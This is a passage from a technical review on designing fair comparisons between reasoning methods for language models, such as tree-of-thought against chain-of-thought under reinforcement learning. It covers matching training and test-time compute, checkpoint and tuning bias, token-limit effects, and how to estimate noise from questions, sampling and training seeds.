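| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 rollouts, more than doubling the extra training raised the programming score by half a point and lowered scores elsewhere. With 512 rollouts, every score kept rising slightly. Both arms used ordinary chain-of-thought. If the 512-rollout arm had also used a new paradigm, the same results could easily have been mistaken for proof that the paradigm overcame a limit of chain-of-thought.

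JustRL gives another reason to doubt that ProRL had found a ceiling. Both started from the same model, and JustRL scored slightly higher on the nine mathematics benchmarks, at 54.9% against 53.1% for ProRL's second version. The comparison isn't quite fair to ProRL, which also trained on programming, science and other tasks. JustRL estimates that it used half of ProRL's compute, but its token budgets for the two projects appear to assume that every response filled the maximum context. Its own total of 1.4 × 10¹¹ tokens matches 4,380 steps × 256 questions × 8 rollouts × 16,000 tokens. JustRL's responses actually averaged 4,000–5,000 tokens for most of the run, so the true ratio could be quite different.

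A plateau in the control is therefore evidence about only one training recipe. A team should at least try the control with more rollouts per question before calling the plateau the limit of chain-of-thought.

### Choosing checkpoints and schedules

Learning curves give a team many scores to choose from, so the team can bias a comparison by accident. Scores vary from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the highest is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring one will, on average, look about 3 points better than it is. Choosing the best checkpoint for both arms doesn't necessarily cancel this out, because an arm with 20 such checkpoints would gain about 1.4 points more from luck than an arm with five.

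In the BroRL results, the choice of checkpoint slightly changes the measured gain. On the reasoning puzzles, the final model with 512 rollouts leads the 16-rollout arm's last checkpoint by 1.6 points but that arm's best checkpoint by only 1.0. The 25.6% that *Parallel-R1* reports for its scaffold is also a peak score.

Always taking the last checkpoint avoids this kind of luck, but training can break down before that point. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a run that scored 60.8% on MATH500 after 3,600 steps but 0.2% 400 steps later, and its accuracy never recovered. Responses had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share with an answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Reporting only the last checkpoint would make the method look worthless, and reporting only the best would hide the breakdown. The team should choose a checkpoint with the validation questions,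 run the test once, and publish the whole curve.

The learning rate schedule can also distort the curves. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards zero over a planned number of steps, and performance often improves as it falls. Comparing the last checkpoint of a 300-step run with the middle checkpoint of a 600-step run at equal compute would therefore favor the shorter run, because its learning rate has already fallen close to zero.

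*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. It compared eleven optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. As the learning rate fell, the optimizers' curves sometimes crossed more than once, so a ranking partway through training could differ from the final one. Reinforcement learning may behave differently, but a constant learning rate avoids the issue, and both ScaleRL and JustRL use one (after a short warm-up in ScaleRL). A team that wants a falling rate should train a separate run, with its own complete schedule, for each budget it compares.

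### Tuning both arms

A badly tuned control can make any new method look good. Wen and colleagues made a model with 100 million weights train up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe for AdamW, the standard optimizer. Developers of rival optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, but none of these optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

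Giving both arms identical settings doesn't solve the problem, because different methods can need different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Similarly, a learning rate chosen for long tree responses could be wrong for chains.

In reinforcement learning, poor tuning can also lower the level at which performance plateaus. Khatri and colleagues found that changing DAPO's clipping threshold changed this asymptote, while another loss function, CISPO, gave nearly the same results across the thresholds they tried. With the wrong threshold, a chain-of-thought control could level off too low, and longer training would not fix it. An advantage in one arm may therefore mean only that its loss function is easier to tune.

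Both arms should get the same number of trial runs, with the same compute for each, and the team should pick the settings on validation questions. The trials also have to be long enough to show how settings perform later in training. Small batches tend to look better early and worse later, so a search based on the first 50 steps would tend to pick settings that start fast and finish low. If only the new method's settings came from long trials, the control would be at a disadvantage even with the same number of trials.

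### Entropy collapse mistaken for a ceiling

Sometimes a curve goes flat because the model has stopped exploring. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy falls close to zero, the rollouts for a question become nearly identical and tend to get the same reward, so they provide little training signal. The score then stops rising, even though the same paradigm might have scored higher with more varied rollouts.

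This may have happened in the two weaker JustRL variants. Their entropy fell to about 0.5–0.6, while the plain recipe's stayed around 1.2–1.4. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that a stronger entropy bonus during training prevented entropy collapse and raised test scores.

Low entropy doesn't prove that a model is stuck. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model finished at 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that how entropy relates to performance depends heavily on the task. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had nearly the same entropy at every step, but the run with the larger batch did much better on other tests.

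To test whether the control's plateau is a real ceiling, the team can restart the run from a checkpoint before the plateau with an entropy bonus, a looser clipping threshold or more rollouts per question. If the score starts rising again, the training settings caused the plateau. If several such attempts fail, a real ceiling becomes more plausible.

Two figures from the training logs can help researchers decide what to try first: the share of questions whose rollouts got different rewards, and the share of responses cut off at the token limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training with a batch size of 768 typically became unstable once 10–15% of responses were cut off. Tree responses are longer, so the tree arm is at least as likely as the control to need fixing, and it should get the same number of attempts at a fix.

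## Matching the computation used to answer

Two models trained with equal compute can still use very different amounts of computation to answer a question. Extra tokens alone can raise accuracy, so the comparison also has to match the test-time budget, the tokens or computation a model may use on one question.

The most informative way to do this is to plot test accuracy against tokens per question as a curve for each arm. The team picks several budgets, each double the last, and uses validation questions to find the best way for each arm to use each budget. A paper that reports one score per arm gives only one point from each curve, and those points are often at different budgets.

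### Counting every token

The count should include everything the model generates for a question. In an invented tree of 16,000 tokens, most of the text never reaches the final answer:

| Part of the tree | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The path that leads to the answer | 3,000 |
| Branches that the model drops | 8,000 |
| Judgements of the branches | 4,000 |
| Summary and final answer | 1,000 |

A paper whose token count included only the successful path and the answer would report 4,000 tokens for this tree, equivalent to two 2,000-token chains. The tree actually uses as much computation as eight such chains.

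Tokens that the model reads can also matter. When an outside program runs a search or a debate, it often sends earlier text back to the model with each new call. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, although it is much faster because the model can read many tokens at once. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes an average of 2,645 tokens per question, or 3,931 tokens when the reasoning that the model rereads is included.

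Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compare three units: the number of calls to the model, the total number of tokens read and written, and money. They calculate the money as

cost = α₁ × (tokens read) + α₂ × (tokens written)

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices. They prefer tokens as the main unit. The number of calls is easy to plan in advance, but it hides a lot when later calls are much longer than earlier ones, as they are in a debate where each participant reads everyone else's last contribution.

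### One tree against eight chains

Suppose that the tree arm answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly, with 16,000 tokens for each, and the chain arm answers 60 with 2,000. For the chain arm, 40 of the questions are easy (each attempt has a 90% chance of success), 30 are medium (60%) and 30 are hard (20%). Eight chains cost as much as one tree. Their score depends on how a program picks the final answer, and on whether the wrong answers agree with each other:

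| Method | Tokens | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 2,000 | 60 |
| One tree | 16,000 | 70 |
| Eight chains, vote, wrong answers all the same | 16,000 | 62 |
| Eight chains, vote, wrong answers all different | 16,000 | 86 |
| Eight chains, a program recognises a correct answer | 16,000 | 95 |

If all the wrong chains for a question give the same answer, the correct answer needs a majority to win the vote. Voting then raises accuracy on the medium questions from 60% to 71% but lowers it on the hard ones from 20% to 3%. If no two wrong chains agree, two correct chains are enough to win. If a program that can recognise a correct answer replaces the vote, one correct chain is enough.

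The tree's apparent ten-point lead could therefore be an eight-point lead or a 16-point deficit when both methods use the same amount of computation. Real wrong answers fall between the two extremes, so the team has to run the vote to learn which method is ahead. If the eight chains score 67, the tree is ahead by three points.

Self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chains, is the usual baseline because it needs no extra training and no judge, but it isn't always the best use of the budget. The chain arm might do better with one very long chain, or with four chains of 4,000 tokens. The team should try such options on validation questions, and do the same for the tree arm, which could, for example, vote over two trees at 32,000 tokens.

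### Game of 24 and the rise of the matched baseline

The 2023 tree-of-thought result on the Game of 24 is usually quoted as 74% against 4%, but a tree for one puzzle took about as much text as 82 chains. Yao and colleagues published a fairer comparison in an appendix, where GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote 100 chains per puzzle:

| Method | Tokens written per puzzle | Published cost | Solved |
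|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chains, most common answer | 6,700 | $0.47 | 9% |
| 100 chains, at least one correct | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49% |
| One tree search | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74% |

Voting did badly because a single chain was right only 4% of the time. Counting a puzzle as solved if any chain is correct is reasonable here because a calculator can check whether an expression equals 24. It would be unfair on most tests, where nobody knows which answer to pick. Counted this way, the fair lead at roughly equal tokens is 25 points, which is much less than 70 but still large.

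The published cost of the tree doesn't fit its token count. Wang and colleagues list GPT-4's August 2023 prices as $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. At those prices the chains cost $0.47, as published, but the tree, with 5,500 tokens written and 1,400 read, should cost $0.37. The published $0.74 would fit if the search read about 14,000 tokens per puzzle, so the decimal point in the count of tokens read may be misplaced. A program that sends GPT-4 many separate prompts could easily read that much. If so, the tree processed about 19,000 tokens per puzzle and the chains about 8,900, and the two methods match only in the number of tokens written.

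In another of the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 wrote short passages, which were scored for coherence out of 10 using a second prompt. Tree-of-thought used about four times as many tokens as a single draft and scored 7.56. A plain draft that the model revised up to five times scored 7.67.

Wang and colleagues then compared seven reasoning strategies on five datasets covering mathematics, common sense and questions that need several facts, with 100 questions from each. They used five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency used 20 calls, one for each independent chain. Multi-agent debate used 18, with six copies of the model answering over three rounds. Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again, used 19.

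At equal budgets, self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on four of the datasets and matched them on HotpotQA, the fifth. In the debate experiment, the six debaters' first round is the same as six independent chains, so debate and self-consistency perform the same up to that point. Once the debaters read each other's answers, their answers become less varied than those of independent chains, which may explain why the gains shrink even as each round takes more tokens. However, on questions where the correct answer was not the most common one, voting became less accurate as the number of samples grew.

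Tree-of-thought beat every other strategy at equal budgets only on the Game of 24 with GPT-4. It won there by a wide margin because the others stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, it did considerably worse than self-consistency.

Wang and colleagues also separated the cost of proposing steps from the cost of judging them. With GPT-4 in both roles, 100 puzzles cost $159.87 and accuracy was 76%. Replacing the judge with the cheaper GPT-3.5 reduced the cost to $33.53 and accuracy to 72%. Most of the money had gone on judging, so a count of proposed steps alone would have left out most of the cost. Judging still mattered, since accuracy dropped steeply when the program pruned branches at random.

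### One agent or several

The models in these early experiments had not learned long reasoning through reinforcement learning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) repeated the comparison with newer reasoning models: one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Answering the questions required combining several linked facts. A single agent received the whole thinking budget, while each of five multi-agent designs divided the same budget among several calls. The table shows accuracy for three of the six systems, averaged over the four models and two datasets. In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer, much as in parallel thinking.

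| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens the ensemble trails by 8.5 points, probably because each worker has too few tokens to reason with. By 10,000 tokens the gap has almost disappeared. A study that tests parallel thinking at only one budget could therefore find a large loss or a tie, depending on the budget. Debate wins at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela note that none of the systems produces a useful line of reasoning at that budget.

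These budgets are upper limits, and the systems didn't use them equally. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the harder dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220–290 thinking tokens as a single agent and 480–570 in a multi-agent design that passes messages through a sequence of steps. The single agent still scored higher, at 33.1% against 28.7%. The budget also covers only thinking, so it seems to exclude the messages between agents. Both differences favour the multi-agent designs, so the single agent's result is more convincing.

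Tran and Kiela also argue theoretically that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full context does, because they are made from that context. This is true, but it has little bearing on a model that fails to use all the information in its context. In their experiments, the sequence of agents overtook the single agent when random words replaced 70% of the context.

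### Refining one answer or writing several

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same, and two correct computer programs may hardly share a line. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, therefore trained a model to judge its own solutions. They started from Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, and tested on 456 hard problems from programming contests. Their procedure runs as follows:

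1. One or more threads each write a solution.
2. The model judges each solution eight times. A thread stops if all eight verdicts are positive.
3. Otherwise, the thread revises its solution in light of one negative verdict and returns to step 2, for up to 16 rounds.
4. A program returns the solution with the most positive verdicts from any thread or round.

One thread with many rounds is sequential refinement, and many threads with one round is parallel generation. The approximate results are:

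| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 60,000 | 0.34 |
| Parallel generation | 160,000 | 0.45 |
| Sequential refinement | 160,000 | 0.49 |
| Sequential refinement, 16 rounds | 500,000 | 0.55 |
| 16 threads with 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 0.61 |

Sequential refinement scored higher than parallel generation at every budget tested. At 160,000 tokens, it led by four points, or about 18 problems, probably because a revision can fix a specific error, while a new thread starts over without using the earlier attempt. However, parallel threads finish sooner and still help after refinement has stopped improving results. Combining the two added six points but used about 15 times as many tokens.

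These totals may not include every verdict. Zhang and colleagues say that judging one solution took about 10,000 tokens after the model was trained in verification. One solution and its eight verdicts would then take 140,000 tokens, leaving only 20,000 of the 160,000 for a second solution or a revision. The verdicts may have become much shorter by the time of this test, or the totals may omit some of them. Both methods use eight verdicts per solution, so an omission would affect both curves, though not necessarily by the same amount.

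Choosing between solutions was a bigger obstacle than writing them. In a test of an early version of the model with eight threads and no revision, accuracy was about 0.43 with one verdict per solution and 0.48 with eight. A perfect judge would have reached 0.54. The final accuracy of 0.61 equals the model's pass@16, the share of problems it solves in at least one of 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts take roughly a million tokens, so a perfect judge would have achieved the same accuracy with about a seventh of the tokens used.

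Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of training for this procedure. In separate training, the model learned to judge solutions and then to write them, always in a single round. In end-to-end training, it practised writing, judging and revising together over several rounds. The separately trained model scored higher with a single solution, 0.38 against 0.34. The end-to-end model caught up at about two million tokens per problem and finished at about 0.61, against 0.60 for the separately trained model.

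A team that tested only single answers would have rejected end-to-end training. But the final lead is only about five problems, so the crossing of the curves is better evidence than the final order. Zhang and colleagues don't report each model's training compute, and they used an earlier checkpoint of the separately trained model because the final one wrote more than 100,000 tokens per solution. Changing the learning rule made a much larger difference than the one-point gap. Another end-to-end model, which compared rewards across the whole batch instead of separately for each turn, reached only about 0.51, although they tested it with at most eight threads and eight rounds.

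### Total tokens and the longest path

Running threads in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation, so a method has two test-time budgets. Total tokens are all the tokens the model writes, and they determine most of the computation. Sequential tokens are the tokens on the longest path that the model must write one after another, and they determine most of the delay. The two numbers are equal when a model writes out a tree in one response, as in *ToTRL*. Eight parallel chains of 2,000 tokens each have a combined total of 16,000 tokens and a longest path of 2,000.

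Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, measured both for several ways of making self-consistency cheaper. These are averages over three mathematics competitions for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Sequential tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 chains, majority vote | 68.6 | 1,101,000 | 31,900 |
| One chain at a time until the vote is clear | 68.6 | 399,000 | 399,000 |
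| Eight chains at a time until the vote is stable | 68.6 | 772,000 | 133,900 |
| Each chain stops when its own answer settles | 63.2 | 890,000 | 27,400 |
| Parallel-Probe | 68.5 | 825,000 | 21,600 |

Sampling one chain at a time cuts the total by 64% but makes the longest path more than 12 times as long. Of these methods, it is the best for a large job that can run overnight but the worst when a person is waiting for an answer.

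Parallel-Probe starts all 64 chains at once and interrupts them at regular intervals to get each one's current answer. It drops chains whose answers keep differing from the majority answer, and it stops all of them once the majority answer has stayed the same for several checks. This reduces the two budgets by 25% and 32%. The saving is possible because, on average, the eventual majority answer first appeared when the chains had reached 31% of the longest chain's length.

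Zheng and colleagues also found that the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B varied substantially with the number and length of the chains, even when their product stayed the same. Neither more chains nor longer chains always helped. A baseline of eight chains at their usual length may therefore score well below the best that the chain-of-thought arm could achieve with the same number of tokens.

### Forced stopping at a token limit

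Researchers often measure a model at a small budget by stopping it before it has finished. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to do this. When the model reaches the limit, a program closes its thinking section, adds "Final Answer:" and lets the model complete the line from what it has worked out so far.

They used this to compare two modes of the same model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the normal mode, the model thinks at length before writing a solution. In the other, the prompt already contains a finished thinking section, so the model goes straight to a step-by-step solution. Both modes use the same weights, so their training is identical.

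With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking scored higher when the model had one attempt, but not when it had two attempts and either could count. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar reversal for a model that reasons about images. It scored 68.9% without thinking, 61.6% with thinking limited to 1,024 tokens and 76.0% with a limit of 16,000.

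Much of this is the effect of stopping. Nie and colleagues express accuracy under a limit b as

accuracy = F(b) × a + (1 − F(b)) × c

where F(b) is the share of responses that finish in time, a is the accuracy of those responses and c is the accuracy of the rest. When Qwen3-8B solved grade-school problems with thinking on and a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished. Of these, 99.0% were correct, compared with 31.8% of the others. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. Without thinking, the model scored 93.1% under the same limit and used only 152 tokens on average.

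Even the 31.8% depends on the researchers' choice to take the last number in an unfinished response as its answer when they found nothing better. Without this kind of fallback, the 56.9% would have been below 6%. Giving the model separate tokens for its answer also helps. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues compared two systems that think only when a quick attempt fails. With thinking limited to 2,048 tokens, the system that let the model read its unfinished reasoning and then write an answer scored 67.2%, while the one without this step scored 55.0% using almost the same number of tokens.

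Methods with the same token limit can also use very different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens on MATH-500, thinking scored 71.0% using 2,567 tokens per question, while answering without thinking scored 68.6% using 684. Nie and colleagues also tested self-consistency, taking a vote over five answers without thinking. It scored 76.6% using 2,685 tokens, only slightly more than thinking used.

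A token limit can favour one training arm even when neither reasons better than the other. Suppose both arms are right 80% of the time when they finish and never when they don't. If 95% of chains and 70% of trees finish within 8,000 tokens, the chain arm scores 76% and the tree arm 56%.

Training under a token limit also teaches a model to finish in time. Zhang and colleagues strengthened this effect by making the reward for a correct solution fall steadily from full value at 60,000 tokens to zero at 90,000. This improved accuracy at a given number of tokens without changing the paradigm. If only one arm has such a reward, or only one has trained under a limit close to the test's, the test partly measures practice at finishing in time, as it may in *ToTRL*.

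The remedy is to test at several limits, including one that almost no response reaches, and to report the share of responses cut off at each. Researchers can also include a mode that suits short budgets. *HyperThink* (2026), for instance, compares its method with thinking that stops at a similar budget and with the model's non-thinking mode.

### A grid of training and test budgets

Training compute and test-time tokens can each change the ranking, so a full comparison needs a grid that varies both. Each cell in this invented grid gives the chain arm's score followed by the tree arm's. The middle row continues the example of one tree and eight chains. Each arm uses its tokens in the way that worked best on validation questions.

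| Training compute | 2,000 tokens per question | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 56 / 25 | 63 / 61 | 65 / 67 |
| Full | 60 / 35 | 67 / 70 | 69 / 76 |
| Double | 62 / 40 | 69 / 74 | 71 / 79 |

At 2,000 tokens, tree-of-thought performs worse regardless of training length, because the model runs out of tokens before it can finish a tree. At 16,000 tokens, it performs worse after half the training but better after all of it. A paper that compared 60 with 70 in the middle row would report a ten-point gain, but the difference at equal budgets is three points.

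The grid also allows a rough conversion between the two kinds of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses a technique's benefit as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. In the grid, doubling the chain arm's training adds two points at 16,000 tokens and switching to trees adds three, so trees are worth somewhat more than a doubling of training compute at that budget. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to make this estimate for the original tree-of-thought method, but they estimated that it uses about 100 times as much compute as an ordinary answer.

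Which cell matters most depends on how many questions the finished model will answer. Using one tree instead of one chain adds 14,000 tokens per question, which an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write. The tree arm's training run in the earlier invented example took 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. After about 540,000 questions, the extra tokens would have taken as much computation as the entire reinforcement learning run.

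## Measuring the baseline and the noise

In the grid above, trees lead chains by three points at equal budgets. In a real experiment, a lead of that size could come from a favourable set of questions, a few lucky answers or a lucky training run. This kind of noise averages out if the team repeats the right part of the experiment. The lead could also come from a badly tested baseline, and repeating the same faulty test would not correct the error.

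### Three sources of variation

A score depends on the test questions, the random sampling of answers (set by the evaluation seed) and the randomness in training (set by the training seed). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls variation from the first two sources data noise and prediction noise.

| Source | What could have been different | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Another test might have suited the model better or worse | More questions |
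| Evaluation seed | The same model might have answered differently | More answers per question |
| Training seed | The same recipe might have produced a different model | More training runs |

If a team trains R models and each answers Q questions K times, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(training) / R + σ²(questions) / Q + σ²(answers) / (R × Q × K)

K appears only in the last term, so sampling more answers from one model makes that model's score more precise but does not change the other two terms.

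Suppose a test has 30 questions, and a model solves ten of them 90% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 10% of the time. With one answer per question, random variation in the model's answers gives the score a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Averaging over 32 answers per question reduces this to 1.2 points. But a different set of 30 questions from the same pool would still shift the score by about six points, and nobody knows how much a second training run would shift it.

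*Why2Speak* (2026) describes three reinforcement learning runs that used the same accuracy reward but different seeds. It measures how much each model's behaviour depends on its written reasoning, and the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a team that trained only once would have reported a significant effect whose direction depended on the seed.

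*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a variant of GRPO with GRPO itself, using 256 answers to each AIME problem. The variant's average accuracy was 1.0 point higher on the seed used for the main experiment, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower on the other two. Its pass@256 was higher on all three seeds, by 4.4 points on the main one and 3.4 and 2.3 on the others, so the gain in pass@256 looks real.

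### Nine puzzles against thirteen

*ToTRL* tested its models on 50 Sudoku puzzles of the full 9×9 size. Qwen3-8B scored 0.18 and the tree-trained model scored 0.26, which is 9 puzzles against 13. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 50 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 50) ≈ 0.08

which is as large as the difference itself. The 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.24.

Both models attempted the same 50 puzzles, but this calculation treats them as two separate sets. A paired test counts only the puzzles that one model solved and the other didn't. In the best case for *ToTRL*, the tree-trained model gained four puzzles and lost none. If the models were equally good, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. If the tree-trained model gained eight and lost four, a split at least that uneven would happen about 39% of the time. Even with no losses, it would need six gains to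 get below the usual 5% threshold, so the Sudoku result can't show an improvement by itself.

The other puzzles add evidence, because scores rose on all seven kinds. If the models were equally good, all seven scores would move in the same direction only about one time in 64, so the tree-trained model is probably better than Qwen3-8B. However, this conclusion covers only one trained model, and a second run of the same recipe might have gained more or less.

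When each model answers every question several times, the paired calculation starts from the difference in accuracy on each question:

standard error = (standard deviation of the per-question differences) / √Q

Pairing helps because a hard question lowers both scores and mostly cancels out.

The bootstrap also gives a paired interval. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) uses it to test a method called CANON. The procedure draws 83 questions at random from the 83 in the paper's AMC test, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models on that draw. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

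CANON led the untrained model by 10.5 points on AMC, with an interval from 5.8 to 15.6. When only the evaluation seed changed, AMC scores had a standard deviation of less than a point, because each score averaged 32 answers per question, so nearly all the width of the interval comes from the questions. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a lead of 2.5 points had an interval from −1.9 to 6.8. Adding the 2024 problems gave a lead of 4.7 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 7.7.

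### Three training runs per arm

If a team trains each arm n times and the scores within an arm have a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin on the difference between the two averages is

t × s × √(2 / n)

The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the team knew the standard deviation exactly. With three runs per arm, the team has to estimate it from six scores, which raises t to 2.78. For a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin is 2.78 × 1 × 0.816 ≈ 2.3 points.

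| Training runs per arm | Margin if runs vary by 1 point |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±4.3 |
| 3 | ±2.3 |
| 5 | ±1.5 |
| 10 | ±0.9 |
| 20 | ±0.6 |

With one run per arm, the team can't estimate s and must take a figure from elsewhere. If the true standard deviation between runs is 1 point, two single runs must differ by about 2.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. If it is 2 points, they must differ by about 5.5. The matched comparisons of parallel thinking described earlier had leads between −0.3 and +3.6 points. With one run per arm, the largest of these would narrowly count as evidence if the standard deviation were 1 point, and none would if it were 2.

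Pairing can help with training seeds too. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports three runs each of GRPO and another method, VEPO, using seeds 0, 1 and 2 for both. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, VEPO's gains over GRPO on the three seeds were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, averaged over six mathematics tests. The margin of error on the mean gain is about ±1.2 points if the runs are treated as unrelated, and about ±0.4 if they are paired by seed. Sharing a seed can give both methods the same questions in the same order, which may be why the gains are so similar. But three gains could also be similar by luck, and two very different paradigms may have little in common even with the same seed.

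Teams that build models for release often train with several seeds and keep the best result. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommends this because a model needs training only once and its users benefit from a lucky run. In a comparison, keeping the best run creates the same bias as picking the luckiest checkpoint. The best of five equally good runs scores on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The team should therefore give both arms the same number of runs and compare their averages.

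### Why published noise estimates differ

Published figures for evaluation noise on the same test vary from half a point to 15 points, mostly because they are based on different numbers of answers.

The highest figures come from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500, with 20 evaluation seeds each, and describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. But on AIME 2024's 30 questions, with one sampled answer per question, the standard deviation can't be much above √(0.25 / 30), or 9 points, so the larger figures are probably the gaps between the best and worst seeds. The standard deviations in their results table are mostly 2 to 8 points on AIME 2024 and usually below 2 on MATH500.

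The developers of the open model Olmo 3 ran each test three times on 14 models. Lambert gives their average standard deviations as 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 0.54 on AIME 2024 and 0.25 on MATH. The AIME figure is low because each score averages 32 answers per question. Multiplying by √32, about 5.7, gives the noise of a single answer per question:

| AIME 2024 | Answers per question | Standard deviation | For one answer |
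|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 1 | mostly 2–8 | mostly 2–8 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 | 0.54 | 3.1 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues | 32 | 0.7–1.2 | 4–7 |

Test size matters for the same reason. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points on a test with 100 questions and 0.2 or less on its largest tests. The model also matters, because questions that it always or never solves add no evaluation noise.

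Averaging over seeds doesn't remove all variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computing clusters, averaging over several seeds, and its AIME 2024 score still differed by up to 8 points. Changing the testing software lowered another model's score from 22.2 to 17.7. Both arms should therefore run on the same machines with the same software.

Estimates of training noise vary more, and no simple conversion reconciles them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen model to reason in Greek, using three runs that differed only in their seed. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of 1,000 questions. They always chose the most likely next token, so evaluation seeds did not affect the scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training noise is about twice the sampling error, apparently by comparing the 7.7-point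 range with the ±3.4 points they expect from the choice of questions. That range is larger than every difference between training recipes that they had measured in single runs.

The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so part of the drop may be a formatting failure. Three runs are also too few to estimate the noise precisely. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The runs used supervised training, so the figure may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

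Several reinforcement learning studies found less variation. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using five seeds for each method. The two reinforcement learning methods varied by 0.8 points on the average of seven tests, but by 2.6–2.8 points on the smallest test, which had 125 questions. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the standard deviation of the average was 0.4–0.6 points. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three GRPO runs that stayed within 0.9 points of each other on every test, but they all started from the same cold-start model. A team measuring the noise in a recipe like *Parallel-R1*, where the cold start is part of the method, would have to repeat that stage too.

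Some of the variation between training runs can come from evaluation noise. Four CANON runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME 2024, while retesting one of the trained models gave 1.2. Subtracting the variances leaves √(1.7² − 1.2²), or about 1.2 points, for training. On AMC, training runs varied by 0.3 points, no more than repeated tests of one model. However, CANON's training on AMC lasted only about a dozen steps, and runs of 300 steps have more time to diverge.

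In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used five GRPO runs to decide which of 1,023 problems were hard. Different runs gave different lists, but testing a single model twice, with 32 answers per problem, reproduced about 81% of the disagreement.

A low standard deviation from a few runs is as suspect as a high one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports standard deviations over three runs of 5.1 points on AIME and 3.2 on AMC, but only 0.2 on the average of its four tests. If the tests varied independently, the standard deviation of their simple average should have been about 1.6 points, so the errors probably happened to cancel.

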